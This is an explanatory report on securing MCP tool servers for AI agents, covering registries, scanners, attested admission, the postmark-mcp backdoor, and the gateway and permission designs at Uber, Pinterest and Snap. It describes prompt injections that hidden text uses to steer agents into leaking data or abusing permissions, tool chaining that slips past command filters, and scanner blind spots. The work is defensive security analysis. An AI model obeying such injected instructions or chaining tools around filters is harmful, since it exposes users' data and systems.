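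| Unregistered servers | Users who connect to one get a prompt to register it | Software drafts an entry, notifies the likely owner and blocks direct calls until vetting is complete |
| Changed descriptions | Clients compare them with the contract, and changes trigger re-review | High-risk actions resume automatically after approval |
| Logs | Calls carry correlation IDs | Logs cover every call, data access and authorisation decision from end to end |
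| Administration | Staff apply policy at the gateway | One console handles approval, monitoring and pausing |

Microsoft does not always make clear which controls are already in place and which are recommended or planned. It writes in one place that there are "no direct calls and no blind spots", but elsewhere it only recommends using the gateway and says it is still working on automatic detection of unknown servers. It also describes pausing risky actions both as current practice and as something clients "should" do.

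Microsoft has since turned parts of the plan into products. Agent 365, which the February account presents as the future single console, went on general sale in May 2026. By June, according to Microsoft (2026), Defender could discover more than 25 types of local agents and MCP servers on managed Windows and Mac computers. Microsoft's documentation says this feature only finds and investigates agents, and does not provide security assessments or alerts. In November Microsoft (2026) released a preview of a continuously updated risk view for agents and reported that customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. These releases are not evidence of how well Microsoft's internal programme works.

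### Changes that leave the description alone

Contract comparison cannot detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps its description. This has already happened with `postmark-mcp`, a package for sending email that impersonated the email company Postmark. Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 harmless versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. According to Koi, the security company that found it, the attacker added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. About 1,500 people or automated systems were downloading the package each week. (Koi's estimate that 300 organisations were affected rests on a guess about how many downloads were in active use.)

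The tool still sent email, as described, so a client comparing descriptions would have found nothing wrong. An organisation that installed only a pinned, approved version would have kept the harmless code until someone reviewed the update, but customers cannot pin the version of a remote server. Outbound filtering might not have helped, because the hidden copies could leave through the same email service as the real messages.

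*ProbeID* checks for such changes by recording a trusted tool's responses to a set of test requests, then later resending some or all of those requests and comparing the answers. In an experiment with 16 agent tasks, altered tools gave the agent wrong values in 15 tasks without this check and in 9 with it. The agent's measured task success was 100% either way, so an organisation watching only whether tasks finished would have missed the problem. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests did not trigger the altered behaviour.

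These checks can require up to 512 calls per tool, and legitimate changes can also trigger them. In the survey of real tools, three changed their answers after a reinstall brought in a different version of a supporting library. The method cannot detect theft that leaves the answers unchanged. `postmark-mcp` would probably have passed, since an email tool can report that it sent a message whether or not it also copied someone else.

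## Checking servers by machine before they are admitted: the AWS registry and attested admission

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers an open-source registry that admits servers based on an automatic scan, whereas Microsoft publishes a server only after human reviewers have approved it. AWS's *Governing AI Assets at Scale with MCP Gateway and Registry* describes the project, which began in May 2025. It quotes an engineer at the travel company Expedia, which uses the software to manage hundreds of servers, tools and skills (instruction files for agents).

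### Registration in the AWS registry

When a team registers a server, a Cisco scanner connects to it and fetches its tool definitions. The scanner can search them for wording known from earlier attacks, using pattern rules written in a format called YARA. It can also use a language model to judge whether a description contains hidden instructions, and it can run Cisco's proprietary analysers.

If the scan finds a problem of high or critical severity, the registry disables the server and tags it `security-pending`. An administrator can review the result and order another scan. All other servers become available without human review, unless the organisation adds its own check. The registry can send each new registration to an outside service, which approves or denies it before the registry saves it. For example, that service could reject any server that writes to a payment system unless a named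 person has approved the server.

Administrators can also rescan the whole catalogue periodically. A server that changes between scans keeps its old result, whereas Microsoft's clients compare the server's description with the approved contract when they connect.

Teams that run separate registries can copy entries between them. A central team can import everything, only the entries on a list, or only those with certain tags. Copied entries are read-only and show which registry they came from. The registry can also import servers from the public MCP registry and from Amazon's managed one. It applies its own scans and access rules to imports, so a server that another team registered first still goes through the central team's checks.

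For a local server, the registry stores only a description and the command that starts it. The server runs on the developer's laptop, so disabling its registry entry would not stop a copy that is already running.

### Measured detection rates

Admission without a reviewer is only as good as the scanner. Three groups of researchers tested Cisco's in 2026, each in a different mode.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested the pattern rules alone. Five of the six authors work at AWS. The team altered real third-party servers to behave maliciously and recorded what happened when an agent used them. The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect, and about 186 of the 1,140 other sessions. Attacks took effect in 38% of the flagged sessions and 39% of all sessions, so a flagged session was about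 as likely as any other to contain a successful attack. But some of the 186 flags may have been correct warnings, because the 1,140 sessions include some with a malicious server whose attack did not take effect.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) switched on the language-model judge, using GPT-5.4, and tested it on 130 servers with known accidental flaws and 130 without. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a third mode, which compares a server's source code with its tool descriptions.

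| Test | Scanner mode | Problem in the servers | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Pattern rules | Deliberate attacks | 15.9% of 731 sessions | 16.3% of 1,140 sessions |
| *VIPER-MCP* | Language model reads descriptions | Accidental flaws | 26.9% of 130 servers | 24.6% of 130 servers |
| Zha and colleagues | Code compared with descriptions | Accidental flaws | None confirmed in 100 servers | Both of its 2 reports |

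The pattern rules failed for two reasons. First, they match fixed phrases such as "sidenote required", which an attacker can reword. A language model could probably recognise many of these rewordings. The second problem is harder to fix. Of the 82 malicious variants that King and colleagues wrote, 52 changed what the server did but left its tool list byte-for-byte identical, so no scanner that reads only the tool list can detect them.

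The language-model judge did badly in the *VIPER-MCP* test because the flaws were in code it had no access to, and because it marked powerful but sound tools as dangerous. None of the three tests included deliberately poisoned descriptions, on which it would probably do better. Its false alarms still matter to anyone using the AWS registry. If an organisation registered 500 harmless servers and the scanner reported a serious finding for a quarter of them, administrators would have to clear 125 by hand.

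Scanners that read the code find more accidental flaws. *VIPER-MCP* is one such scanner. It traces how text from an agent can reach a dangerous function, then tries to carry out the attack. It caught 120 of the 130 flawed servers with no false alarms, and took about 15 minutes per server. The comparison favours it, because it had originally discovered 67 of the 130 flaws. If it caught all of those again, it caught 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Scanning 500 servers would take about 130 hours of machine time, which would cost far less than 500 hours of human review.

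SCAN-MCP, built by Zha and colleagues, also looks for tools on one server that are dangerous when used in sequence. In their example, `execute_command` blocks commands that delete files, but an attacker can use `write_file` to put the forbidden command in a script and then run the script. On 100 servers, SCAN-MCP made 150 reports, and analysts reproduced 124 of them (83%), including 19 of the 20 that involved a sequence of tools. The other analysers that Zha and colleagues ran, apart from Cisco's, had between 19% and 51% of their reports confirmed.

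SCAN-MCP relies on the server's developer being honest, and *VIPER-MCP* looks for mistakes in handling input, so neither tests for malice. King and colleagues got much better results on deliberate attacks by training detectors on the system calls a server makes while it runs, combined with its tool list and the agent's transcript. One detector caught 92% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the other sessions. Falco, a widely used rule engine for system calls, flagged every session with its default rules. These detectors judge a session after it has finished. An organisation could run a new server in a trial session before admitting it, but a patient attacker would make the server behave well during the trial.

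### Attested admission, step by step

Scanning is meant to predict what a server will do. An alternative is to check who vouches for it. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (May 2026), Metere proposed an extension to MCP for this. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without giving the model every tool on it, which might include one that deletes all messages. The scheme has five parts.

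1. **Signing.** Whoever vouches for the server, normally its operator, signs a short document offline. The document names the server, its publisher, its version and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. It can also list the web hosts on which it is valid. The server publishes the document at a fixed web address.
2. **Trusted keys.** The organisation that runs the agents keeps a list of public keys it accepts, with the classes of data each key may vouch for. In strict mode, the software locks this list when it starts.
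3. **Verification.** Before the first tool call, the client or gateway fetches the document and makes eight checks in order. The document must be a valid one for an MCP server, and it must carry a signature and name a key. The key must be on the organisation's list, must not have expired and must have permission to vouch for the stated class of data. The signature must be genuine, the class must be high enough for the task, and the server's host must be on the document's own list if it has one.
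4. **Tools.** Admitting the server does not admit its tools. The organisation writes a closed list for each server, and the client refuses a call to any other tool before sending anything over the network.
5. **Logging.** The client records each decision in a log whose entries are cryptographically chained, so that an auditor can detect deletions.

Each class of data has a numerical rank. In the default scheme, public data has rank 0, internal data 1 and confidential data 2. A server with class *s* may take on a task that requires class *r* only if rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*), so a server cleared for internal data fails the seventh check if the task involves confidential data.

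In strict mode, the client refuses the connection if any check fails. In open mode, it makes the same checks but issues a warning instead, and the organisation can choose to continue.

Public servers, including Google's Gmail server, do not publish these documents yet. Enclawed skips the eight checks for Gmail and relies instead on the closed tool list and a connector that it signed itself. The tool list therefore provides most of the protection in the case that prompted the proposal.

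Metere leaves several threats to other controls. An admitted server could misuse the tools on its list, and the scheme does not inspect the data that passes through a call. Metere assigns the detection of drift to a separate monitor, which would record each tool the first time it observes the tool after admission and compare later versions with that record. If a tool was hostile from the start, the monitor would compare later versions with the hostile one.

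### What a signature proves

To create a digital signature, the signer applies a private key to an exact sequence of bytes. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed those bytes and that nobody has altered them since. This check does not test what the code does when it runs, so malicious code signed by its author also passes. A signature is evidence of good behaviour only if someone examined the software before signing it, and it is only as reliable as that examination.

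The document signed in Metere's scheme also omits the server's tool list and any hash of its code. It gives a version number, but none of the eight checks compares that number with the software running on the server. The operator of an admitted server can therefore replace the code without invalidating the signature. If the document has no list of hosts, someone else could copy it to another server and pass the same checks there, unless the organisation authenticates its servers in some other way.

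Other schemes cover individual tool definitions. A separate draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, includes signatures on them. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* defines a tool fingerprint, a hash of the tool's description and input format. Neither method would detect a change to the tool's code if its definition stayed the same, whereas a hash of the whole package would.

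### Tests and standing of the proposal

Metere reports that all 48 automated tests pass. In a larger trial, the small language model Llama 3.2 generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the closed list, and 14,378 forged documents, and the software refused them all. This was almost certain in advance, because the list accepts only exact matches and the model had no private key to sign with. The trial is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but it does not measure how many real attacks those rules would stop. The automated tests exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document from the wrong host. Metere fixed this by adding the list of hosts.

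The proposal is not part of MCP. In June 2026 Metere wrote that the extension had yet to be submitted to the protocol's maintainers, although the paper's acknowledgements cite a companion proposal numbered 2809 in the project's repository. The MCP project has a Security Interest Group that vets such ideas and passes them to the responsible working group. The group's agenda includes server attestation, admission and later drift, but not Metere's proposal by name. The proposal also needs an update, because it presents the document either at a fixed web address, which still works, or through the opening handshake, which the protocol has since dropped.

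### The postmark-mcp package

Jellick (2026), an engineer at the agent company Obot AI, argued in an April talk that a registry is most likely to be breached through a compromised server that the registry's owners trusted too quickly. The `postmark-mcp` package, which secretly copied users' emails to an outside address, fits that description better than early accounts suggested.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September, so all 15 harmless versions appeared within about two days. Koi, however, described a tool that developers had come to rely on, and warned that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week is close to the package's lifetime total of 1,643.

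A scan of the tool definitions would almost certainly have passed version 1.0.16, because the attacker had copied Postmark's own code from GitHub and Koi found only one added line. The 52 variants that left the tool list identical show the same pattern. A search for known vulnerabilities would also have found nothing. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a scan report on the later version 1.0.18, lists no known vulnerabilities and no exposed passwords or keys, although it classifies the package as malware. Checking against lists of known malware would have worked only after a delay. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database, dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

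Scanners for accidental flaws would probably have missed the added line too, because it contained a fixed address and did not depend on input from an attacker. The line is much easier to find by comparing the new version with the old one. Koi's software flagged 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and its researchers then found the line. A current language model, prompted to explain the difference between the two versions, would very probably have detected that the email tool now copied every message to an unfamiliar address.

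Pinning the package to one approved version would have protected an organisation only if it had approved version 1.0.15 or earlier. It had only two days to do that, and anyone who first installed the package after 17 September could have pinned the malicious code. The start command in a registry also has to include the version number, because a laptop may fetch the newest version if the command gives only the package's name.

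Whether a signature would have helped depends on whose signature the organisation required. The attacker could have signed every version with their own key, and the signatures would have been valid. If the organisation had accepted only Postmark's key, it would have blocked the package from its first day, because Postmark had no part in it and had not yet published its own server on npm, the package registry where the fake appeared. This rule protects against impersonation, but not against a real publisher who turns malicious or loses control of the key.

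Metere's scheme fetches its document from the server's web address, but a package that runs on a laptop has no web address. In strict mode, the client would therefore have refused `postmark-mcp`, along with nearly every other public server. If the organisation had reviewed version 1.0.15 and made an exception, the closed tool list would not have stopped the theft, because sending email was the tool's approved function.

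A waiting period would have been simpler and more effective. An organisation that refused any package or release less than two weeks old would not have installed version 1.0.16 before the public warning on 26 September. But waiting delays security fixes, so urgent updates need an exception, and it works only if someone else discovers the malware in the meantime. Waiting does not help with remote servers, or when an organisation has already installed the package. The developer deleted `postmark-mcp` from npm after Koi got in touch, but the copies on users' machines kept working, and a security team could remove them only if it knew where they were.

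## Uber and Pinterest: two ways to put internal services behind central controls

The `postmark-mcp` package came from an outside developer, but large companies also want agents to use internal services, such as those that hold trips, payments and system logs. Engineers wrote most of these services for other programs to call. Uber generates tools from them automatically and sends every call through one gateway. Pinterest's teams write small tool servers themselves, and several components check each call before it reaches the data.

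### Generating tools from service definitions

Uber has more than 10,000 internal services. In an April talk, *How Uber Runs 60K AI Agents*, Somasundara and Tehrani (2026), the heads of the company's agent platform, said that teams had been building their own connections to these services, and that other teams couldn't reuse most of these connections. More than 1,500 agents were active each month, and they ran over 60,000 times a week. Checking each run for one minute would take 1,000 hours a week, or about 25 full-time reviewers.

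Each service has an interface definition, a file that lists the operations other programs can request, with their inputs and outputs. Uber turns these files into tools in five steps:

1. A crawler reads the definitions on a schedule and creates a virtual server for each service. A virtual server is an entry in the gateway's registry, with no program of its own.
2. A language model writes a description of each operation, based on its name and the comments engineers left in the file.
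3. The crawler registers every new tool as disabled.
4. The team that owns the service decides which tools to enable, and can rewrite their descriptions.
5. Each edit becomes a proposed code change. Security software scans it, and if the scan finds no problem, the change goes into use with the scan report attached.

Uber published the full design in October 2026. *Inside Uber's software factory*, a summary by Port, which sells tools for software teams, quotes the design's main rule: "Discovery doesn't imply exposure". For example, if a service has the operations `GetTrip` and `CancelTrip`, the crawler makes a tool from each, but agents can't call either tool until the owner enables it. The owner might enable only `GetTrip`.

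This spreads the work of review across the people who know each service. InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026) gives a total of 5,000 tools, or about six per server. At an assumed ten minutes per tool, an owner would need about an hour for each server. The whole company would need more than 800 hours, but no central team would have to find them. (Uber's own counts vary. A post from August says 1,000 servers, and neither post defines a server. Both numbers are far below 10,000, so they probably leave out services whose owners have enabled nothing.)

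The owner's review has to catch the language model's mistakes. The model works from names and comments, not from the code that carries out the operation, so it cannot describe a side effect that nobody wrote down. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that mismatches between descriptions and code are common on public servers. Uber does not report how often owners correct the generated text. An owner who knows the service well may also approve a description too quickly, because they read what they already know into the text.

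Some teams at Uber write their own servers instead of creating them from a definition file. The crawler detects these servers while they are running and lists their tools, again marking them as disabled. Servers from outside vendors go through more scanning and stricter checks than internal ones.

### What the gateway checks on each call

When an agent calls an enabled tool, the gateway checks the caller's permission, converts the request into the format the service expects and forwards it. The service needs no changes. Access rules can name people, services or agents. They apply to a whole server, with exceptions for single tools.

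The gateway removes personal information from responses by default, so the data gets some protection even if an owner forgets about privacy. This does not protect all confidential information. A list of planned price changes, for example, would probably pass through unchanged because it contains no personal information.

Uber's gateway also blocks write operations to critical services and logs everything it lets through, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*. In the talk, Somasundara described the blocked operations as those that could bring down a critical service. Issuing a refund would not bring down a service, so this kind of block might let an agent issue thousands of wrong refunds unless another rule stopped it.

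Access rules that name both people and agents work only if the gateway can identify who started the task. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes an engineer who asks an on-call agent to deal with an alert. That agent asks a second one to investigate, and a third changes the alert's threshold. Under Uber's old system, the change appeared under the third agent's name, and nobody could trace it to the engineer.

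Now each agent must get a new access token from a central service before it contacts the next agent or the gateway. The service first checks that the agent is running where Uber registered it. Each token works for a few minutes at only one destination and lists every person and agent involved so far. If the investigating agent calls a tool, the gateway receives a token listing the engineer, the on-call agent and the investigating agent, in that order. The token exchange takes less than 40 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

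Uber could not add this at the gateway alone, because each agent has to pass the list along. The company therefore built the exchange into the software kit its developers use to write agents. In May it was still moving older agents to the new system. Until it moves an agent, that agent's calls to other agents can leave gaps in the record.

### Choosing single tools and fixing their inputs

Uber's staff can build agents without writing code. They can give an agent individual tools from a server instead of all of them, and they can set a tool's input to a fixed value so that the model doesn't choose the value itself. Tehrani presented both features as ways to make agents more reliable, because models sometimes pick the wrong tool.

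They also limit the harm prompt injection can do. Suppose a team builds an agent that posts a weekly summary to its chat channel. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) mentions a messaging vendor whose server has 34 tools. If the agent had all 34, an instruction hidden in a document could make it search private conversations or message someone outside the team. If the builder selects only the tool that posts messages and fixes the channel, the hidden instruction can still change what the agent writes but can't send it to another channel. The model cannot change these settings because they are part of the agent's configuration, but anyone who can edit the agent can.

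Builders also have a financial reason to choose fewer tools, because vendors charge for models by the token, a fragment of text. Medisetty found that installing more than 100 tools added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the start of every session, which the agent then sent again on each turn.

Uber saves tokens in a different way for coding agents. *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (Medisetty and Huda, 2026) describes a single tool server that can find and call any other tool behind the gateway, and a later version that runs from the command line. A coding agent now searches the catalogue and loads the tools it needs. The gateway applies the same access rules, but the agent can reach every tool those rules allow instead of a short list that someone chose for its task. This makes a hijacked agent more dangerous than it would be with the short list.

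The gateway can also trim a response to the fields the agent needs. This is not a reliable security measure because the model selects the fields, and an injected instruction could cause it to request every field.

### Pinterest's small hosted servers

Pinterest runs its tool servers in its own cloud and allows local ones only for experiments. Tan Wang, a Pinterest engineer, writes that the company chose many small servers over one large one. For example, the Presto server queries company data, and the Spark server helps engineers diagnose failed data-processing jobs.

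Using small servers lets Pinterest set different access rules for each one and keeps the list of tools in the model's context short. It also means more programs to deploy and maintain. Early on, teams complained that they had to set up a lot of infrastructure before writing any useful code. Pinterest then built a shared deployment system, so teams now write the tools and the platform runs the servers.

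At Pinterest, a server must have an owning team, an entry in the registry, and approval from security, legal and privacy reviewers before it goes into production. Some servers also need a separate generative-AI review. The reviewers decide which groups of employees may use the server, and Pinterest's network enforces that decision.

Wang reports 66,000 tool calls a month by 844 users, or about 78 calls each, "as of January 2025". January 2026 is much more likely. Anthropic had released MCP only two months before the stated date, and Wang describes a year in which Pinterest went from mild interest to a working system. sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026), which quotes the post at length, also dates it to 19 March 2026. Wang's figure cannot be compared with Uber's 60,000 runs a week, because a single run can include dozens of calls.

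### One query at Pinterest

Suppose an engineer who works on advertising asks the company's chat assistant for last quarter's revenue.

1. **Sign-in.** The engineer has already logged in to the assistant. This produced a signed token that contains their identity and the groups they belong to, and the token travels with every later request.
2. **Registry.** The assistant asks the registry which servers it can use and whether this engineer may use the Presto server.
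3. **Network proxy.** The request passes through Envoy, a program that sits in front of Pinterest's services. Envoy checks the token's signature and expiry date and copies the user's name and groups into the request's headers. It also enforces broad rules. The production assistant may contact the Presto server, for example, but not experimental servers.
4. **Business group.** The Presto server accepts the connection only if the engineer belongs to an approved group, such as Ads or Finance.
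5. **Tool.** A check attached to the tool `get_revenue_metrics` admits only advertising engineers. Someone in Finance could pass the fourth check and fail this one.
6. **Query.** The server runs the query, and a shared library logs the request and the result.

Most Pinterest employees use the chat assistant every day. The group check lets the company add the Presto server to the assistant without giving all of them access to revenue data. Some servers require a valid token even to list their tools, so every request in the log has a name attached.

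Pinterest's engineers never see a consent screen, although under MCP's own authorisation standard they would normally log in to each server separately. ByteByteGo's engineering newsletter article *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem* points out that Pinterest can skip this only because it controls every part of the system. A company that uses vendors' servers would probably still need the separate logins.

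None of these checks detects prompt injection. If the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a document to fetch revenue figures, its request carries the engineer's valid token and passes every check. Pinterest's guidance requires a person to approve sensitive or expensive actions, such as overwriting a table, but an ordinary read may not count as either. People can also approve actions in batches, which reduces the number of approval requests but makes it easier to overlook a bad action in a long list.

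Pinterest has one control that could help here, the ability to restrict tools to certain chat channels. The company makes its Spark tools available only in channels where staff give support for Airflow, its job scheduler. An injected instruction in any other channel could not trigger them, whatever the user's permissions.

### Calls with no user behind them

A scheduled job has no user to sign in, so a Pinterest server can instead accept the identity of the calling program, which the company's network proves with a cryptographic certificate. Pinterest allows this only for tasks that read data and where a mistake could do little damage. A nightly job that collects error messages might qualify, but one that corrects billing records would not. The log then shows only which program made the call, so investigators have to find the responsible person some other way.

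At a company with a lot of automation, calls from automated programs can outnumber the rest. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes a system with more than 60 servers and 1,100 tools. In one week of October 2026, employees and Snap's assistant, Casper, made about 1.6 million calls through it, and automated programs made several million more. If Snap adopted Pinterest's rule, it would have to show that most of its traffic was low-risk and read-only, or authorise it another way.

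Snap has a stricter rule than Pinterest for agents that act for a person. Both the person and the agent must have permission for a call to a restricted tool. If an engineer may delete records but the agent Casper may only read them, Casper cannot delete anything on the engineer's behalf. An injected instruction therefore cannot make Casper use permissions that only the engineer has. Uber's tokens make the same kind of rule possible because they name both the person and the agents.

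### How the two designs compare

| | Uber | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tools | A crawler and a language model, for most internal services | The team responsible for the server |
| Who decides what agents can use | The service's owner enables each tool | Reviewers approve each server and its user groups |
| Where most access checks happen | At the gateway | In the registry, the proxy and the server |
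| What one team's mistake can expose | An operation on its own service | Tools on its own server |
| What a central mistake can expose | Potentially every tool behind the gateway | Many servers, unless their own checks hold |
| What people still review | New tools and changed descriptions | New servers and sensitive actions |

Uber's approach takes much less work per tool, which matters when a company has thousands of services with similar interfaces, but those interfaces suit programs better than models. When Medisetty passed the 50 rows returned by one database query straight to a model, they used 1.4 million tokens. A script that ran the same query and returned a summary used 900 tokens. A Pinterest team can design a tool around the questions people ask, but has to write and maintain the code.

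The designs also differ in what happens when someone forgets a step. A new tool at Uber stays disabled if the owner never looks at it, but if a Pinterest developer forgets to add the check to a tool, that tool is probably open to everyone who can connect to the server. Pinterest could avoid this by making its shared library refuse any tool without a check.

Uber's rule is also clearer about later changes. A new operation appears as a disabled tool, and a new description needs the owner's approval. Wang describes a full review before a Pinterest server enters production but doesn't mention another when the team adds a tool. Both companies would have to rely on their ordinary code reviews for changes to the code behind a tool.

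### The case for one gateway, and its limits

The delivery company DoorDash, which has built its own gateway, argues that a gateway gives security staff a single place to enforce access, withdraw permissions and audit calls, and that every agent benefits when engineers improve it. If an agent at Uber starts misbehaving, staff can cut off its access at the gateway instead of contacting the owners of 800 servers.

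But if everything depends on one gateway, a failure there affects everything. Running several copies protects against a broken machine, but not against a bad rule, because every copy will load it. An attacker who took control of the gateway could also misuse the calls and tokens passing through it. Gateways have flaws like other software. Agent Security Index's *The best open-source MCP gateways in 2026* (2026) tells users of Docker's gateway to install version 0.42.2 or later because of a known vulnerability.

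DoorDash limits the damage by sending internal and external traffic through separate proxies, so that an attack from the internet does not directly reach the internal one. The two proxies still share some code, so a flaw in it could affect both. Pinterest uses a second check inside each server. ByteByteGo argues that if one layer is misconfigured, the other will still catch unauthorised access. This is true of a mistake in Envoy's rules, but both layers rely on the same token, so both can wrongly allow access if an administrator puts someone in the wrong group or an attacker steals a valid token.

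A gateway also cannot monitor what a server does after accepting a call. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, a July 2026 article by an engineer whose team runs such a system, describes an example in Microsoft's Azure MCP server. The server expected the identifier of a cloud resource, but an attacker could supply a web address instead. The server would then contact that address and send its own identity token, which the attacker could use to reach whatever the server could reach. At the gateway, this would have looked like a normal call from an authenticated user, because the token leaked over a separate connection. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March.

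Other flaws follow the same pattern. Of the 30 vulnerabilities from early 2026 that the article examines, 13 let a caller's input run as a command or as code on the server. Another six were in tools for testing and managing servers, which often sit outside the gateway. The article reports that its author's own team had left a testing tool open on the internal network with no login.

The objection applies less to Uber's generated tools, which have no server code of their own to attack. The risk moves to the services behind them, which engineers wrote to receive requests from other Uber programs. Some of these services may mishandle strange input that those programs never sent but that a model under an attacker's influence might send. Uber's hand-written and third-party servers still have the weaknesses that InfoQ describes.

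InfoQ calls the gateway "necessary" but "insufficient", and recommends putting each control at the earliest point where it can be trusted. Automatic checks should reject unsafe code before a team releases a server. Testing tools should require logins and run on an isolated network. Each server should be able to contact only approved addresses, with credentials that cover only its own task. InfoQ also recommends comparing tool descriptions with the approved versions, as Microsoft does. It lists this comparison among the jobs that belong outside the gateway, but its own design does it in the gateway, so the gateway can do somewhat more than the article's summary suggests.

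This is a good answer to the objection, because removing the gateway would not make servers' behaviour any more visible and would leave hundreds of teams to write their own access checks. However, InfoQ's evidence comes from known flaws and one team's experience, and it does not measure how many attacks the extra controls stop. InfoQ also cites Uber and Pinterest as examples of its layered approach, which is only partly right. Both companies check a call several times, but most of those checks control who may make it and would not have stopped the Azure server from sending its token to an attacker.

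The extra controls also slow agents down and create work. In InfoQ's tests, running each tool in a temporary isolated environment added 50 to 200 milliseconds per call. An agent that made 40 calls in a row would take two to eight seconds longer, which matters little for a background job but which a person waiting for a reply would notice. Staff also have to update the lists of approved addresses whenever a server needs to contact a new one. Alerts for unusual behaviour took two to three weeks of normal traffic to become reliable, and longer for servers that agents rarely used.

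## Experiments on permissions: who is calling a tool and with how much authority

Access checks like those at Uber and Pinterest can fail if a program uses its own authority when it should use the caller's. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected statistics on how people used it. To save these statistics, the compiler had permission to write to any file in its directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

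The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user can't pass the compiler a capability that the user doesn't have.

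An AI agent with its own credentials can make the same mistake. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of user or agent and resource, the agent becomes a confused deputy when it opens a resource for which:

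(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

### Three ways to assign permissions

Suppose a finance clerk asks an assistant to email customers about overdue invoices. The personnel department uses the same assistant, so the assistant can also read salaries. Each tool's owner has a policy on what any agent may do with the tool.

| Permission | Clerk has it | Assistant has it | Tool policy allows it | Shared service account | Clerk's full credentials | Intersection rule |
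|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoices:read` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `email:send` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `invoices:edit` | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| `payments:approve` | Yes | No | Yes | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| `salaries:read` | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

With a shared service account, the assistant uses the same login for everyone, and the tools check only that login. The clerk could therefore look up salaries through the assistant, and the payroll system's log would show only the assistant's name.

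An AI assistant with a clerk's full credentials can't read salaries if the clerk isn't allowed to. But an instruction hidden in an invoice could make it approve a payment, because the clerk has that permission.

The intersection rule allows only what all three parties permit:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ tool policy

This leaves `invoices:read` and `email:send`, which are enough for the task. Snap's rule that both the person and the agent must have permission covers the first two terms. The third matters because a user may ask for something that the organisation running the agent prohibits, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

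Even under this rule, a hidden instruction could make the assistant email all the invoices to an outsider, using only the two remaining permissions. Surapani and colleagues therefore also apply least privilege to the details of a call, such as the recipient or the amount. A tool policy that allowed email only to the customer's address on file would block this attack.

The rule also blocks some legitimate work. If the clerk asks the assistant to correct a wrong invoice, the tool policy blocks the request, and the clerk has to correct the invoice by hand. A company could easily end up with many such cases if nobody maintains the lists.

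For a scheduled job, only the agent's permissions and the tool policy apply. Companies can also choose a different arrangement for each server. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent that makes one query with the employee's authority and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A separate backend program sends the agent's email after someone approves the message.

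### Servers that do not check who is calling

To apply the user's permissions, a server or gateway has to know who the user is. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 6,137 open-source server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and found what they call caller identity confusion in 2,846 of them (46.4%). A server has this flaw if it carries out a call without confirming that its authorisation covers that caller. The count includes servers that make no check at all.

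For example, some Slack servers log in with a powerful token when they start and then use it for every call. Any program that can reach such a server can read or post messages through it. An attacker doesn't need to see the token, and the requests Slack receives look like normal ones from a legitimate account.

The team's software, MCPAuthChecker, works in three phases:

1. It finds the places in the code where a tool call starts to run. This is harder than it sounds, because developers register tools in many different ways.
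2. It traces each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for an authorisation check on the way.
3. If it finds a check but cannot determine whether the check applies to every call, it runs the server and makes a test call. If the call succeeds without a new authorisation, the server is relying on an earlier one.

In a manual check of 100 projects, the software detected authorisation correctly in just over 90% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 4% to 5%.

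The detailed results cover only 5,400 of the projects. On that base, the share with the flaw is 52.7%.

| Result | Projects | Share of 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks authorisation properly on each call | 2,554 | 47.3% |
| Makes no check | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| Checks once and reuses the stored result | 242 | 4.5% |
| Checks while running, but incompletely or from shared memory | 1,639 | 30.4% |

(A project can appear in more than one of the last three rows.) A project's popularity is not a reliable sign that it is safe. Of the 66 projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 43 had the flaw.

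The access an attacker gains depends on the server. Some servers let the attacker control a browser, mouse and keyboard. One Git server accepts only commands that begin with `git`, but an attacker can still run any command on the machine by changing Git's settings so that it starts another program.

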